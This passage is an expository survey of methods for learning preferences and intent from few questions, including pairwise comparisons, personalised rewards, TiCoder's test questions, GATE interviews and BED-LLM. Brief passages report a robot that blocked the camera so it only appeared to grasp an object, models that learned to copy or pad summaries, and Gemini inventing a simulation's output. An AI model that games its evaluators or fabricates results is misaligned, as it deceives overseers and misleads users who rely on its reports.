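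The number of comparisons needed falls sharply if the pages differ in only a few ways. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that every item has a known position on a map with d dimensions and that a person prefers whichever item is closer to their ideal point. Suppose the front pages differ only in how colourful and how crowded they are. For each comparison, the builder can draw a line halfway between the two pages, and the owner's answer shows which side her ideal is on. After a few answers, her ideal must be in a small region. Most of the remaining lines miss that region, so the builder already knows how she would answer those questions.

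On this two-dimensional map only about 12 million orders are possible, so the minimum number of comparisons drops from 525 to 24. In general, the minimum for n items in d dimensions grows roughly as d log n. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm skips every comparison whose result can be deduced, and in simulations with 100 items it never used more than twice the minimum. They compare this to an eye doctor, who can search millions of possible prescriptions with a few "better or worse?" questions.

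The saving depends on choosing each question based on the earlier answers. If the builder picks pairs at random, they need at least about 3,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs to have even a 50% chance of determining the whole order.

It also depends on the map. If the owner mainly cares whether a page shows the shop's cat, and the map has no dimension for cats, more questions about colour and crowding won't find the page she wants. Jamieson and Nowak had a milder version of this problem when they mapped 100 sounds using people's judgments of how similar they were. Even with all the data, the best two-dimensional map contradicted 23% of the comparisons. With answers to 14.5% of the questions, their algorithm got 31% of the comparisons wrong. Asking the rest could have lowered that error rate by about eight percentage points. Adding a third dimension lowered both error rates by only two points.

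The listeners probably made some of the remaining errors themselves, and repeating a question doesn't reliably catch those. To address this, Jamieson and Nowak compare both items with others that seem to lie between them and count each answer as a vote on the original question.

How the options are produced can matter too. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a tree of replies, in which several share an opening and then branch, instead of writing each reply separately as is usual. They drew the pairs for comparison from the ends of the branches. In theory, for varied tasks with limited data, n of these comparisons reduce the uncertainty about rewards by up to log n ÷ log log n times more than n comparisons of separate replies. With more data, the advantage can reverse.

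Both arrangements used about 20,000 comparisons, and models trained with the tree won 65% of the head-to-head contests. Evaluators can also skip the shared opening, which cut reading by about a fifth on average but saved almost nothing for summaries of dialogue. GPT-4 supplied the comparisons and judged the contests, so it isn't clear that human judgments would show as large a gain.

### One person's reward from a few answers

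Companies that train language models on comparisons usually pool everyone's answers into one reward function. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that when 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer the other, a model that always gives the more popular reply disappoints the same 49% every time.

A separate reward function for each person would take far too many answers. Several groups have therefore used the same kind of saving as Jamieson and Nowak, and describe a person's reward as a weighted sum of shared features:

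her reward = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + w_d × feature d

A neural network learns the features from many people's comparisons, so nobody has to name them. They may turn out to be things like formality or length. For a new person, the features stay fixed, and the system uses a handful of comparisons to learn how much weight that person gives each one. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tested such a model on both simulated users and real volunteers. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies. Its method also learns from a large pool of unlabelled replies by predicting how each user would judge them and keeping only the confident predictions.

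| Source | Who answered | Answers per new person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | Simulated users | 10 | Predicted about 70% of choices |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Simulated users | 5, 10 and 20 | Personalised replies won 77%, 83% and 85% of the time |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 28 volunteers | 15 | Personalised replies won 67% of the time |
| Xu and colleagues | Chatbot Arena users | 12 | Predicted 81.0% of choices, against 78.1% for one shared model |

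The gains are smaller with real people. The simulated users wanted a combination of a few fixed traits, which is close to what these models assume. The volunteers' 67% is clearly above the 50% that would mean no gain, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be from 57% to 77%. On Chatbot Arena, 12 answers raised accuracy by about three percentage points, and several other personalised models did worse than the shared one. People probably agree on most choices between chatbot replies. The gain was larger for summaries of Reddit posts, where Xu and colleagues' method predicted 70.1% of new users' choices and the shared model 64.3%.

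Choosing the questions well helps here too. Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 questions picked because their answers were uncertain did as well as more than 40 random ones. They also compared answers with descriptions that people had written of how they wanted a model to behave. Replies that followed the descriptions beat ordinary replies 61.9% of the time. With the reward model, the figure was 76.7% after five answers and 80.2% after ten. But language models supplied the answers and judged the replies, so this is only weak evidence that a person's answers would beat that person's own description.

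The shared features have to be learned from data that records who gave each answer. When Barreto and colleagues learned features from pooled answers and then fitted weights to a new user, the resulting model did no better than one with no personalisation. Under their theory, it is also better to ask more people than to ask each person more questions, because with a fixed number of people some error remains however many questions each one answers.

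*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a new user as a mixture of earlier users rather than by a list of features. To predict which of two new screens she would prefer, the system looks up how those earlier users chose between similar-looking screens. For the yarn shop owner, a few comparisons at the start could carry over to every page of the site, as long as some of the earlier users shared her tastes.

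### Reward functions that comparisons can't tell apart

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the better and worse replies score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. These scores rank both pairs correctly, but they also put the worse reply to the first prompt far above the better reply to the second. Comparisons between replies to the same prompt can't show whether that is correct.

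The solution is to push the average of each pair towards zero, which turns both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5. This makes the scores usable, but it treats the two pairs as equally good on average, which they may not be. Similarly, the yarn shop owner's choice between two drafts shows which one she likes better, but the builder has to ask her whether she would accept either of them.

More serious errors appear when the system reaches situations that the comparisons didn't cover. Suppose that in every pair of clips so far, the robot that rotated further also jumped higher. A reward for rotation and a reward for height then fit the answers equally well. The two rewards give different scores to a high jump with no rotation, so only a comparison that includes such a jump can show which reward is right. A robot that trains on the height reward will soon make that jump, so there is good reason to keep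 asking for comparisons during training.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. In the table-tennis game Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Its reward function had captured only part of the goal, and training led the player into situations where the missing part mattered.

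New questions don't help if the person can't see the difference between the behaviors being compared. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. A person watching from that camera angle would have given the same answers whether the robot was grasping the object or only seeming to. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

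Large numbers of answers don't remove the ambiguity either. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) used 60,000 human judgments about summaries. The researchers asked people only to make sure the summaries were accurate, but people preferred sentences copied whole from the original, and the model learned to copy. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people tended to prefer the longer of two summaries, and the models ended up writing summaries of the maximum permitted length. Preferring the longer of two short summaries could mean wanting a little more detail or wanting as much text as possible.

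## Programs selected by yes-or-no answers about tests

A question about a computer program can be more exact than a choice between two summaries, because running the program on an input shows what it does. A *test* pairs an input with the output the program should give, and people who can't read the program can often still say whether the pair is right. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two American universities, uses these judgments to choose between programs. The user describes a function in words, a language model writes many candidate programs and tests, and the system asks the user whether a particular test should pass. It then removes every program that contradicts the answer.

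*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its system with a request for a function that returns true if a text "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The request doesn't specify how many sequences the text may have, so the system asks whether `aa_bb_cc` should return true. The user wants exactly two sequences, so she says no. The system then asks about `aa_bb`, and she says yes. It gives her a ranked list of the programs that are consistent with both answers, along with the test she approved.

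### Which test to ask about

In the experiments, the language model wrote 100 programs and 50 tests for each request. TiCoder runs the tests on the programs and prefers the test that splits the surviving programs most evenly:

score = smaller group ÷ larger group

Each test splits the programs into those that pass it and those that fail it. An even split scores 1, and either answer from the user removes half the programs, as with the best questions about the yarn shop's site. A test that all the programs pass, or all fail, scores 0.

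Suppose the model has written only eight programs for the underscore request. The table shows which texts each program accepts:

| | Program accepts | `aa_bb_cc` | `Aa_bb` | `aa__bb` | `aa_bb` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two lowercase words, one underscore | no | no | no | yes |
| 2 | The same, but with capitals allowed | no | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | Two lowercase words, one or more underscores between them | no | no | yes | yes |
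| 4 | The same as 3, but with capitals allowed | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | Two or more lowercase words | yes | no | no | yes |
| 6 | Two or three lowercase words | yes | no | no | yes |
| 7 | Lowercase letters and underscores in any order | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 8 | Any text with two joined lowercase words somewhere in it | yes | yes | no | yes |
| | **Score** | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 | 0 ÷ 8 = 0 |

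The system first asks whether `aa_bb_cc` should give true. The user says no, which removes programs 5 to 8. `Aa_bb` and `aa__bb` each split the remaining four programs in half, so both now score 1. The system asks whether `Aa_bb` should give false, and the user says yes, which removes programs 2 and 4. She also agrees that `aa__bb` should give false, which removes program 3 and leaves program 1.

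Real candidates rarely divide this neatly, but the scoring rule still helps a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, Lahiri and colleagues found that TiCoder's top program was right 84% of the time after five answers, compared with 58% when the tests were chosen randomly.

The rule ignores programs that crash, so it can waste a question. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the highest-scoring test used an empty list. Of 80 different programs, 8 passed the test, 11 failed it and 61 crashed, for a score of 8 ÷ 11 = 0.73. The function had no defined result for an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined", a third option that TiCoder offers for such cases. That answer removes no programs.

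### Judging an output and producing one

Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method on 15 programmers, nine of them academics. Each participant did three tasks. Each task came with five programs, four of them buggy, and the participant had to find the correct one or say that there wasn't one. For one task they saw all five programs straight away. For another they first judged two proposed tests, and for the third they saw only the tests' inputs and supplied the outputs themselves. If they answered the test questions correctly, the system removed one or two of the buggy programs before showing the rest.

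| | No questions | Judging a proposed output | Supplying the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done correctly | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Reported cognitive load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The rise from 0.40 to 0.84 was statistically significant, but the rise to 0.64 was not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the mental effort people reported. Task times did not differ significantly.

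Having fewer programs to check explains part of the improvement, but probably not most of it. Eliminating one or two programs raises the chance that a blind guess succeeds from 20% to between 25% and 33%. The tests also gave people concrete examples to think with. Participants without tests struggled even to ask the experimenter what a task meant until they had made up an example. But the researchers picked tests that were sure to expose at least one bug, and each condition covers only about 15 attempts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

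One task shows why judging an output can be easier than producing one. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output agreed with it, but half of the people who had to supply the output wrote 3, the first gap inside the list.

This doesn't prove that judging is more reliable. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that some of the people who agreed with 0 might have agreed with 3 just as readily. In the underscore task, however, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone who judged them noticed. One of them was `true` for `Hello_world`, which is an easier mistake to spot than a missing 0.

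### The benchmark result

In the larger evaluation, Fakhoury and colleagues ran TiCoder on 591 short Python problems, using a reference solution to each problem instead of people to answer the system's questions. Real users may misread a question, so the results are an upper limit on what they could achieve. The researchers report that the share of problems on which the system's first program was correct rose by an average of about 46 percentage points within five interactions.

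That average is for a variant in which the reference solution also supplied the correct output whenever a proposed output was wrong. It is also higher than the paper's detailed results support. Across the seven models listed, the average gain is about 33.5 points for this variant and about 26 with yes-or-no answers alone.

The strongest models gained less. On MBPP, the larger of the two benchmarks, GPT-4-turbo started at 69.8% and reached 80.7% after one yes-or-no answer and 83.1% after five. The answers only help select among programs the model has already written, and all 100 of its programs were wrong on 13.1% of the problems, so it couldn't have gone above 86.9%.

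Fakhoury and colleagues also compared one answered question with a fuller specification. They gave GPT-4-32k all of a problem's validation tests in the request, and its program was right 80.9% of the time on MBPP and 70.4% on HumanEval. With one yes-or-no answer and no tests in the request, the figures were 81.6% and 76.1%. But the question had an advantage, because TiCoder could choose from 100 programs. Using the validation tests to choose from 100 programs would presumably have worked at least as well.

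Today's models make far fewer mistakes on problems this short, which leaves less for the questions to correct, but they still can't tell what a vague request means. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pattern that matches dates. Even a better model has to guess whether the day or the month comes first.

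### One wrong answer removes every correct program

Suppose the user in the eight-program example had carelessly said yes to `aa_bb_cc`. The system would have eliminated programs 1 to 4, including the only correct one. It would then have used its remaining questions to choose among four wrong programs, and offered her one that was consistent with all her answers.

Any wrong answer makes the system remove every correct program, because they all give the correct output and so contradict the answer. At the yarn shop owner's 15% error rate, five answers in a row would all be right only 44% of the time. In the study, people who misjudged a test never saw the correct program, and could succeed only by saying that none of the programs was right.

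The simplest remedy is to let people skip a question, which Fakhoury and colleagues consider essential in practice. This helps people who know they are unsure, but it wouldn't have helped those who were confident that the missing number was 3.

Another remedy is to require more than one contrary answer before removing a candidate. Prasad and colleagues built PICK, a tool that chooses between text-matching patterns, among other things, by asking people to accept or reject example texts. In early trials, one contrary answer removed a pattern, and many people eliminated every candidate. When the researchers raised the threshold to two, this happened noticeably less often. PICK also keeps earlier answers on screen, and changing one can bring a pattern back.

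In the main study of text patterns, 50 people chose from a list of four patterns and another 50 judged examples without seeing the patterns. The second group did significantly better on three of the four problems. On the one of these three that the first group found hardest, 72% of people judging examples found the right pattern, compared with 22% of those choosing from the list. On another problem, where none of the patterns was correct, 66% of the second group eliminated all four, while 26% of the first group rejected the whole list. This last result may overstate the method's benefit, since people who answered inconsistently could also have eliminated every pattern. A threshold of two also requires more questions, and it can't work when two patterns differ on only one possible text, so PICK lowers the threshold in those cases.

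A system can also lower a program's weight instead of removing the program, as in the yarn shop example. If the eight programs start at 12.5% each and the assumed error rate is again 15%, the careless yes to `aa_bb_cc` lowers program 1 to 3.75%. If the system asks again and the user says no, program 1 returns to 12.5%. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) proves that, for a broad class of problems, a version of this method needs close to the minimum number of answers. The proof requires the assumed error rate to be higher than the real one, so it is safer to guess high.

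Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, used weights with people who couldn't read the programs. Eleven students with no computer science background helped to translate 240 English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A model called Codex proposed the programs, and the system searched for a tiny database on which they gave different results. For one question, the program had to list the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty program listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then kept the names that were on both lists. If Alice Jones has only a dog and Alice Smith has only a cat, that program returns "Alice", and a person who knows no SQL can see the mistake.

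The students picked the right output only 72% of the time. Each question received between four and five answers on average, and if the errors were independent, all of those would be right about 22% of the time. Strict removal would therefore have lost the correct program in most cases. With weights, 75% of the final programs were correct, compared with 59% of Codex's first choices. Database experts had also scored 75% when they wrote the original translations. Some queries required more than a small judgment, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456, and several students found the work boring.

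Language models can also give the answers. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) groups programs by their outputs and has a model compare every pair of groups. The group with the most wins advances, so one wrong answer doesn't necessarily decide the result. If eight programs all behave differently, this takes 28 comparisons, which is reasonable for a model but not for a person. The model's only evidence of what the user wants is the written request, so it can't account for this particular user wanting exactly two words.

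### What approved tests are good for

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase to mean turning what a user wants into statements that a computer can check. He places TiCoder at the least demanding end of a range of methods for doing this. More demanding methods use conditions that the computer checks every time the program runs, or conditions that software can prove for all possible inputs. The most demanding methods use specialised languages in which a specification is complete enough for software to generate the program from it.

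Once the user has a program, programmers can rerun the approved tests after every change, as *regression tests*, to check that no edit has broken something the user agreed to. But tests cover only the inputs they contain. In the eight-program example, a function that always returns false would agree with all three of the user's answers. The system never asked whether `aa_bb` should give true, because all eight programs accepted it and the answer wouldn't have helped choose between them.

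The best questions for choosing a program are not always the best tests to keep. It would be sensible to end by asking the user to approve one or two ordinary examples on which all the candidates agree. The scoring rule never selects such examples, so checking them could also reveal a mistake that every candidate shares. Speed and readability need a separate check, since programs with identical outputs can differ in both.

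More general conditions can have gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification, written by GPT-4, for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers rated it as strong. But an empty result meets those conditions even when the lists share elements. An automated check found the gap by replacing the correct outputs in a set of tests with wrong ones and seeing whether the specification still accepted them. Such checks need correct outputs to start from, and ultimately only the user can confirm those.

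Most of the evidence so far comes from short, self-contained functions. Real programs store data, respond to outside events and depend on other programs, which makes the right output harder to state. Programmers also spend most of their time changing existing code, so their intent includes everything that should stay the same. Lahiri lists both as open problems, along with the computation needed to find good questions. TiCoder finds them by generating many versions of a program and looking for inputs on which their outputs differ, which takes a lot of computation when each version is a large block of code or spans several functions.

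## Interviews conducted by a language model

TiCoder works because a computer can run the candidate programs and compare their outputs. Preferences such as a person's taste in articles can't be run as code, but a language model can still ask people about them. In 2023, Li and colleagues tested whether a model could interview people about their preferences well enough to predict their later judgments. They called the approach *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE, and many later interview methods build on it.

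The experiment had 388 participants and three tasks. The model had to learn which online articles a person would like to read, when the person thinks it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text the person would accept as email addresses. Each session lasted up to five minutes. GPT-4 then used the session record to predict the participant's judgments of new cases.

Each participant used only one method. In three of the groups, GPT-4 asked the questions:

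- **Examples.** GPT-4 invented a case for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine or the address `user@subdomain.example.com`.
- **Yes-or-no questions.** It might ask whether the person enjoys articles about health and wellness.
- **Open questions.** It might ask which hobbies the person enjoys, and why.

A fourth group got no questions and wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. For the article task, two more groups labelled real articles from a pool of 160,000. One group got random articles, and the other got articles from 15 clusters in turn, to make the selection more varied.

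Participants could answer any question at any length, even a yes-or-no one. When GPT-4 asked one participant about stealing bread because the store was closed, even though they could afford it, the participant said no and added that it would damage the store. The reason probably gave GPT-4 more information than the "no" did, so an answer in this experiment could carry much more than one bit.

### Interviews against written descriptions

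Li and colleagues scored each method by how much it raised the probability GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual answers from its level before the session. They reported the gain at the end of the five-minute session and a second score that also rewarded early gains.

Interviewing generally helped. The gain over no session was statistically significant for articles and stealing bread. For email addresses, it was significant only when GPT-4 asked about examples.

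The comparison with written descriptions was closer. Li and colleagues counted interviews as doing better in 6 of 10 settings on the final score, and in 7 of 10 when speed also counted. (Three kinds of query on three tasks make nine combinations, so it is unclear what the tenth is.) Only yes-or-no questions beat written descriptions on every task. With about 30 people per method, the experiment was too small to establish a difference on the bread task. For articles, GPT-4's questions also did significantly better than labelling real articles, and open questions did best. One open answer about hobbies can cover dozens of articles, rather than the single article covered by a label.

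People rated the interviews as no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and mostly as less demanding. Yes-or-no questions and examples were the easiest. Since every method took the same five minutes, this is decent evidence that short questions can match or beat a written description without taking more time or effort. It isn't evidence of a large advantage. When Li and colleagues instead measured how well GPT-4 separated yes cases from no cases, the overall pattern held, but the gains were smaller and noisier.

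An interview can only help where people differ, because if everyone accepted the same email addresses, GPT-4 could learn the rule once and apply it without interviewing anyone. Participants' answers to the test cases had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, out of a possible 1. Many cases split people almost evenly, while on others nearly everyone agreed.

### Why describing an email address made things worse

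On the email task, GPT-4 predicted people's judgments slightly better without their written descriptions than with them. This may be noise, since only 26 people wrote descriptions. But some of them did describe rules they didn't follow. One participant insisted on .com or co.uk, then accepted an address ending in .edu. GPT-4 already has a good idea of what most people accept as an email address, so a mistaken rule makes its predictions worse.

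Showing the person an .edu address would have exposed the mistake in seconds, which may be why example queries were the only kind with a significant gain on this task.

People also overestimated how much their descriptions covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who wrote about articles rated their coverage at 5.3 on average before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. Among those who wrote about stealing bread, the average rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

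An interview might also change what people want, which would make its predictions look better than they are. To check this, Li and colleagues compared how many people said yes to each test case after an interview and after writing a description. The proportions were similar, so there was no sign that the interviews had pushed people in one direction. The check can't detect shifts in opposite directions that cancel out, and it can't detect a change that writing a description would cause as well. (Later experiments on framing test more directly whether questions create the preferences they are supposed to measure.)

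Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 playing the participants. They gave it short biographies for the article task, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons, and moral outlooks for the task about stealing bread, such as a Kantian code of ethics. With articles and email addresses, the methods that worked best on simulated people also tended to work best on real ones. On the moral task, the simulated results didn't predict the real ones. Few people decide about stolen bread by applying one named theory, so one line about a person's ethics was probably too little information for GPT-4 to answer as a real person would.

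### Expected information gain

GPT-4 chose its own questions in these interviews. Its instructions were to ask the most informative question it could, but neither GPT-4 nor the researchers calculated how informative any question was. Li and colleagues suggested that a more principled way of choosing questions might work better.

The usual calculation is the *expected information gain* that Bıyık and colleagues used to choose comparisons for their robots: the uncertainty about the answer, minus a second term, the uncertainty that would remain if the intent were known. With the robots, the second term allowed for people guessing between options that were too alike. In an interview, it also allows for vague questions. Suppose the builder of the yarn shop's site is considering four equally likely designs. Customers pay online in two of them and only reserve in the other two. The builder has three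 possible questions:

| Question | Chance of "yes" if she wants payment | Chance of "yes" if she wants reservations | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the intent were known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the site feel modern? | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0 |
| Do you want to sell online? | 90% | 60% | 0.81 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Should customers pay on the site? | 95% | 5% | 1.00 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

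The first question is so vague that her answer depends on whatever "modern" brings to mind that morning. She is equally likely to say yes whichever design she wants, so all four designs still have a probability of 25% after she answers. The question looks promising only because the builder can't predict her answer.

People actually ask questions like the second one. An owner who wants reservations may well say yes to it, because a customer who reserves a skein online has more or less bought it. The builder would need to ask about eight questions this unclear to expect as much information as from one clear question about payment.

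Another way to calculate the gain is to find the expected drop in uncertainty about the intent. Four equally likely designs have an entropy of 2 bits. If she says yes to the payment question, the probability of each payment design rises to 47.5% and that of each other design falls to 2.5%, which leaves 1.29 bits. The drop is 0.71 bits, the same as in the table. The two calculations always agree when the probabilities are consistent. The version in the table is usually easier, because a question may have only two or five possible answers while the possible intents are endless.

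When the intent fully determines the answer, the second term is zero and the best question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. TiCoder's preference for even splits works because a program always gives the same output for the same input. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also assumed that intent determines the answer in their ten-product test, which they ran on 150 sets of similar items, such as cables or phone cases. Their method also beat a model that reasoned in writing about what to ask, and it still did better when a nearly right product earned partial credit.

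The assumption is reasonable for facts about a cable, but not for tastes. In an example from Choudhury and colleagues, a system meant to learn which films someone likes asks about their favourite ice cream. People's answers vary a great deal, so the question scores very well if the system selects only for unpredictable answers, even though it reveals nothing about films.

### BED-LLM

Choudhury and colleagues built BED-LLM to use the full calculation. BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that chooses experiments by how much they should reveal. In Twenty Questions, the system has the language model list at least 15 possible targets, if it can find that many, and draft 15 questions. For every combination of target and question, the system gets the model's probability for each answer, then uses these probabilities to calculate the gains.

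When the researchers asked a model 200 times for a famous person who fitted the answers so far, it often repeated a handful of names, such as Vincent van Gogh. BED-LLM therefore prompts the model for one long, varied list of targets and gives every name on it the same weight.

The lists also contain mistakes. In one game, GPT-4o-mini's list still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after earlier answers had established that the target was male and associated with civil rights. BED-LLM has the model check every name against each earlier answer separately, and drops a name if the model gives any of those answers less than a 20% chance of being right for it.

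The test covered 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 other things, from everyday objects to mythical creatures. The system never saw these lists, and a language model that knew the target answered the questions. With GPT-4o asking and answering, these were the percentages of targets found within 20 questions:

| How the system chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
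| The model asked whatever it thought best | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| The model reasoned in writing first | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Most even split of the possible targets | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| BED-LLM without the second term | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| BED-LLM's questions, but the model picked one by judgment | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| BED-LLM without checking names against earlier answers | 25 | 52 | 19 |

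Across the six models tested, BED-LLM's success rate at finding targets was on average 37.4 percentage points higher than that of a model with no constraints on its questions. It also beat every other version in the table for every model and category.

The second term mattered most for celebrities, where leaving it out lowered performance by 22 points, and least for animals, where leaving it out lowered performance by 5. This makes sense because "does it have fur?" has a definite answer for nearly every animal, while many questions about a celebrity don't. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking whether the target prefers thrash metal to death metal. The answer is hard to predict, and knowing who the target is would make it only slightly easier.

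Checking the list of possibilities against what the person had already said mattered even more. Without this check, the calculation could start from possibilities the person had already ruled out, and the system did worse on animals and other things than a model with no method at all.

The method is slow. With one of the larger models, the 100 animal games took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes when the model just asked. The extra time is spent on computation, so the person doesn't have to answer more questions, but they would notice the pauses in a live interview.

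Twenty Questions is also a favorable test for a method like this, because there is one right answer and the answerer knows it. To test something closer to real preferences, Choudhury and colleagues took 200 people's film ratings from a public database and had a model turn each person's ratings into a paragraph about their taste. A second model played that person. The system asked five multiple-choice questions, each with "none of the above" as the last option, and then recommended ten films, which the model playing the person scored from 1 to 5.

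The films BED-LLM recommended got higher average scores than those recommended by a model that chose its own questions. The version without the second term did no better than that model, as expected from the ice-cream example. BED-LLM's improvement was smaller than in Twenty Questions because the model's own questions were already fairly good. The improvement was clearest when the questioner and the simulated person came from different model families, which is the more realistic case.

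No real person answered any of these questions. Li and colleagues found that simulated readers were a fair guide to real ones for choosing articles, which is somewhat reassuring because choosing films is similar. Assuming the same about an interview on someone's moral views would be riskier.

### Reasoning models that do without the machinery

A year later, much of this machinery seemed unnecessary. *From Prompts to Posteriors* rebuilt BED-LLM and ran it on Twenty Questions about animals with three newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For comparison, the paper also gave each model a single set of instructions to think of up to ten animals that fit the answers so far, propose up to ten questions, calculate the expected information gain of each and ask the best one. No outside program checked the model's list or calculations. The instructions alone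 did as well as BED-LLM, and better at some points in the game.

This is probably the most important result of 2026 for these interviews, because anybody can type such instructions into an assistant. The calculation still matters, since the instructions require it and the earlier models in BED-LLM's test did much worse when they picked by judgment from the same list of questions.

There is less evidence from people. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a graduate-level annotator compared two possible next questions at each of 200 points in guessing games and chose the one that seemed better at narrowing down the remaining candidates. The annotator did not know the target or the questions' calculated gains. The annotator chose the question with the higher calculated gain in 153 cases (76.5%). Agreement was 72% where the two questions had nearly the same gain and 86.5% where the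 difference was somewhat larger.

So the calculation mostly picks questions that a careful person would also call informative. But only one annotator judged the questions, and judging a question is different from having to answer it. A live interview could still go wrong in ways that the formula doesn't measure and the annotator wouldn't notice. For example, the most informative question might be tiring or faintly insulting.

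### Information about what

More information about a person isn't always useful. The yarn shop owner might have strong views about which wool suppliers deserve a mention, so a question about them could score very well even if she would be happy with either version of the supplier page. *VISTA* (2026) uses a few survey answers to predict how someone will answer other questions. To avoid this problem, it chooses each survey question by how much the answer should reveal about those other answers, and ignores information that would only sharpen its general profile of the person. It can also stop earlier for people whose answers have revealed more.

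An interviewer can also use the calculation to choose the kind of question, which Li and colleagues fixed in advance for each group. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) presents an interviewer for investment decisions that can ask the investor to choose between two portfolios, compare two priorities or state a firm rule, such as a limit on risk. The interviewer estimates the information gain of each candidate question on a common scale and asks the question with the highest estimate. If the investor types a comment instead, a language model converts it into evidence about the same priorities, so "I love volatility" counts towards a higher tolerance for risk.

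A system that mixes types of question and always asks the one with the highest score will keep asking types whose large predicted gains seldom occur. Tiwari and colleagues had to correct the scores using the actual gains from recent questions of each type. In tests with simulated investors, their system gave better recommendations than earlier methods in the first few turns, but its recommendations became less stable later in the interview.

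When a group shares a decision, the system can also choose whom to ask. *Whom to Query for What* (2026) selects both the question and the respondents, and uses similarities between people to predict the answers of those it didn't ask. On one survey dataset, with 10% of respondents questioned in each round, its predictions were 17.1% more accurate than the best competing method's after the first round and 12.6% more accurate after the fourth. The yarn shop could ask a few regular customers which front page they prefer and predict the other customers' answers from theirs.

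### Whether the model's probabilities are coherent enough

All these calculations depend on probabilities from a language model, and those probabilities aren't always consistent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate chat, gave a candidate who is not a Democrat a 55% chance. Someone who bought a bet paying $1 on each outcome at those prices would spend $1.05 and get back exactly $1. The same model also gave a higher probability to Russia controlling at least 75% of the Donbass by a certain date than to it controlling at least 70%, which is impossible because control of at least 75% is also control of at least 70%.

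The researchers tried 30 such tests on three models. When the related questions were in separate chats, most kinds of test revealed a contradiction more than half the time. When the questions were in the same chat, Gemini contradicted itself in 10% of the tests and a newer model, Gemma 4, in one of the 30. The models seem able to follow the rules of probability when their earlier answers are in the same chat.

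Those tests count any contradiction, however small. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far a model's probabilities were from being coherent. Exact coherence was rare, but small adjustments were generally enough to make the probabilities coherent. Small errors probably don't matter much for choosing questions, since the system only needs to know which question is best. In one of BED-LLM's games, the ranking of five candidate questions had settled by the time the list held ten possible targets, even though the estimated gains were still changing.

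Larger errors can appear when a model has to combine several answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested this with invented proteins, and the instructions stated every probability, so the correct result could be calculated. In one example, the correct probabilities after a single measurement were 97% for one protein and 3% for another. Gemma 4 answered 64% and 36% without reasoning, but got both right with reasoning. Across all the tests, every model without reasoning gave the true answer a final probability that was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal questioner would have given it.

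Harder versions needed a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but could not run one, so it made up the output and assigned a probability of 85% to a protein whose real probability was 26%. When the researchers let it write and run code, it answered 27%.

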